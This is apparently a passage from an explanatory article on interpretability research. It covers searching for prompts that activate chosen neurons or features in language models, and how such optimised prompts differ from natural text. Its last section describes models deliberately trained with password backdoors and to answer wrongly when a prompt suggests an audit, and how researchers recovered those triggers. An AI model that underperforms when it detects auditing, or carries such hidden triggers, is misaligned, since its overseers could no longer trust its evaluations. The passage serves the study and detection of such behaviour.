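Two prompts found for one neuron show how λ affects the choice. A fairly natural prompt has an activation of 7.34 and a cross-entropy of 3.48, while a garbled one has an activation of 10.16 and a cross-entropy of 8.16. The garbled prompt has the higher objective when λ = 0.1 (9.34 against 6.99), but the natural one does when λ = 1 (3.86 against 2.00). The finished set therefore contains the best prompts found at each trade-off, and a researcher can choose among them afterwards.

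Gradients predict the effect of a small change, but replacing a token is a large one, so they are only a guide and searches often get stuck. To escape, EPO periodically discards all but one of its prompts. Even so, in 60 runs on the same neuron from different random starts, the highest activation reached in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. A failed search is therefore poor evidence that no text would activate the neuron strongly.

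Thompson and colleagues also ran EPO on random directions in the residual stream, which have no known meaning. They tested 50 directions in each of seven layers of Pythia 12B. Without a limit on cross-entropy, EPO reached higher values than the highest found in 100 million tokens of ordinary text. When they required text about as predictable as the training data, ordinary text did slightly better. So a search can push the model's internal state far in almost any direction, but much of its advantage comes from text that few people would write.

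### The "example" neuron

Thompson and colleagues' most detailed case is neuron 5 in layer 10 of Pythia 12B, which responds to phrases that introduce an example. It is active on "for example", "i.e.", "eg", "so if" and the Spanish "ejemplo". The table lists some of the 12-token prompts the searches produced, arranged by the phrase at or near the end of each prompt. Ordinary text of this length has an average cross-entropy of 3.7, and they count any value below 6 as normal.

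| Phrase | Type | Cross-entropy | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| so for example | ordinary | 3.48 | 7.34 |
| (so if | ordinary | 4.95 | 6.52 |
| Exsample | misspelling | 3.89 | 5.04 |
| For exampl, | misspelling | 6.85 | 8.06 |
| (ie example, if | stacked | 3.81 | 6.71 |
| for EX'd example | stacked | 7.25 | 8.85 |
| example f.ie. | stacked | 8.02 | 7.43 |
| example, (after garbled text) | highest activation | 8.16 | 10.16 |

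The neuron also responds strongly to "exmaple", a string that a researcher could find only by scanning a very large amount of text. Thompson and colleagues take the stacked prompts, which combine several example phrases, as evidence that the neuron detects several phrases and activates more strongly when more than one is present. They suspect that "example f.ie." exploits circuitry that detects "example" and "i.e." separately.

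The table gives this idea only limited support. The most natural stacked prompt has a lower activation (6.71) than an equally natural prompt containing "so for example", and the prompt with the highest activation ends with "example" and a comma. The words before the phrase differ in every row, so they could account for any of these differences. A fairer test would add "i.e." to a prompt that already contains "for example" and leave the rest unchanged.

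The name "example neuron" also fits only the upper part of the neuron's range. Many unrelated prompts produce activations of up to about 5, and the neuron responds almost entirely to example phrases only above that level. This would be expected if the neuron serves several features and example phrases are the strongest. "Exsample", at 5.04, is barely above the level that unrelated text can reach. A search that raised the neuron from 0 to 4 would therefore give little evidence that the resulting input is related to examples. The lower activations may still affect the model's output. If later layers use the neuron's value in proportion, an unrelated prompt at 4 has half the effect of an example phrase at 8.

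Some neurons have no clear meaning even at their highest activations. When Thompson and colleagues applied the same method to neuron 1000 in layer 3, the searches found prompts that activated it more strongly than the best ordinary text, but these prompts mixed numbered list items, words such as "module" and the word "depending".

The study doesn't show what happens to the output when a prompt raises the "example" neuron's activation. In a separate experiment, Thompson and colleagues optimised the output instead of a neuron. They searched for prompts that made a chosen word the most likely next token, excluding prompts that contained the word. For "dog", one result was "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your". The prompts for the "example" neuron also aren't clear cases of a false reading, since even the misspelled ones contain a recognisable attempt at "example".

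### Searching compared with describing

*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) later compared the two approaches, along with other methods, on activating 205 features that sparse autoencoders had found in Gemma 2 2B and a Llama model. In one method, GPT-4o wrote a text using a description of the feature and the ordinary texts that activated it most. Another method, EPO, used neither the description nor those texts. The researchers counted only outputs with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, roughly the range of human-written text.

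EPO's text activated the feature more than GPT-4o's for 97 per cent of the features, and more than the best ordinary text for 95 per cent. GPT-4o's text beat the best ordinary text for only 17 per cent, partly because the descriptions it followed were sometimes wrong. One feature responded mainly to the number "1", which EPO found, while GPT-4o followed a misleading description. A person who writes a sentence from a formula or a label could be misled in the same way.

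*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) improved the search. It first builds several separate families of prompts by adding likely words, then refines them by replacing tokens, using suggestions from both gradients and the model's own predictions. It activated 79 per cent of 486 Gemma 2 2B features more strongly than EPO did. The tests also show that the gradient is a weak guide to which replacements will help. Among the 1,024 replacements ranked highest by the gradient, those near the bottom were almost as likely to help as those near the top, although the largest improvements were concentrated near the top.

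They also questioned whether making prompts fluent is useful. For 60 features, three raters, including an author of the paper, judged how easily they could see each feature's pattern in its prompts. Adding a fluency penalty to a simpler search did not clearly change the ratings, and strong penalties lowered the activations. Prompts with higher activations tended to be easier to interpret, even when they were gibberish. Fluency may still matter to someone who wants the text to pass as ordinary writing, or to a researcher studying how the model responds to text that real users might send.

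The gains in both studies are in activation. Cardoso and colleagues measured activation and readability but did not test whether any of their prompts changed what Gemma wrote.

### What optimised prompts look like

In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) examined prompts built for a different purpose. They started with a natural prompt and searched for a garbled one that would make the model continue in nearly the same way. They did this for 17 open models of up to 3 billion parameters and a small model they had trained on children's stories. For "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass", the search produced a prompt that begins "Bee Squeak Dickie paw" and ends with "dancers" and a full stop.

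To find out which tokens mattered, the researchers deleted them one at a time and measured how much the predicted continuations changed. In the "Bee Squeak" prompt, deleting the final full stop scored 16.23, deleting "Bee" scored 2.75, and deleting any other token scored less. Across the models, the most influential tokens were mainly punctuation and nouns in both optimised and natural prompts, so this pattern alone doesn't mark a prompt as artificial. The prompts differed more clearly in the two models whose training text the researchers could check, where the optimised ones relied more on tokens that were rare in training. The researchers suggest that the model may have learned less about these tokens, which could give the search stronger signals to follow.

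Optimised and natural prompts also produce different activations in the model. Melamed and colleagues trained sparse probes, like those used to find the French neuron, to tell the two kinds of prompt apart from the activations at the last token. Probes using a small subset of the activations were highly accurate, but probes trained the same way to separate one set of natural prompts from another did little better than chance. Zeroing the most informative activations generally affected predictions about as much on natural prompts as on optimised ones, so the model does not use these activations only for optimised prompts.

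The search for these prompts targeted the output and had no fluency term, so prompts that EPO optimises for a neuron may be harder to detect. The result still affects how to interpret any search, because an optimised prompt may also put the rest of the model into an unusual state, which could change the output whatever the chosen neuron does.

### From activation to behaviour

Graham and colleagues also tried to change what models write. In one of their examples, a short story, economists examine a young politician's healthcare plan and find it to be either "rash" or "sound". To make "rash" more likely, the search replaced one earlier sentence with a barely grammatical one that mentions shingles, fever and a headache, which unexpectedly favours the medical meaning of "rash". The search optimised the model's scores for the two words, without targeting a neuron or feature.

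Optimising an input to change the model's output works badly when a partly correct input has no effect. Researchers trained several models to answer science questions wrongly whenever the prompt contained a password, then searched for text that made wrong answers more likely. They recovered one-token passwords in 5.1 per cent of attempts and never recovered passwords of two or three tokens. Half of a password doesn't change the answers, so the search has nothing to guide it until it finds the whole password by chance.

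They had the same difficulty with a model trained to answer wrongly when a system log in the prompt indicated an audit. Searching for prompts that caused wrong answers never produced text resembling such a log. They then trained a linear probe on examples of the trigger to find a direction in the model's internal state that tracks whether the prompt suggests an audit. When they optimised text to increase activation along this direction, the prompts came much closer to the real trigger, and the model answered wrongly nearly 100 per cent of the time.

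This is the strongest result of these searches, because the researchers chose an internal target, wrote text to raise it and saw the behaviour they predicted. However, the target was a direction rather than a single neuron, and they had trained the behaviour into the model. The reading also wasn't clearly false, since a prompt that resembles an audit log should raise it. They don't report removing the direction to see whether the model then answered correctly, so some other part of the model that recognised the same text may have caused the wrong answers. The method also requires examples of the trigger, which someone looking for an unknown weakness would not have.
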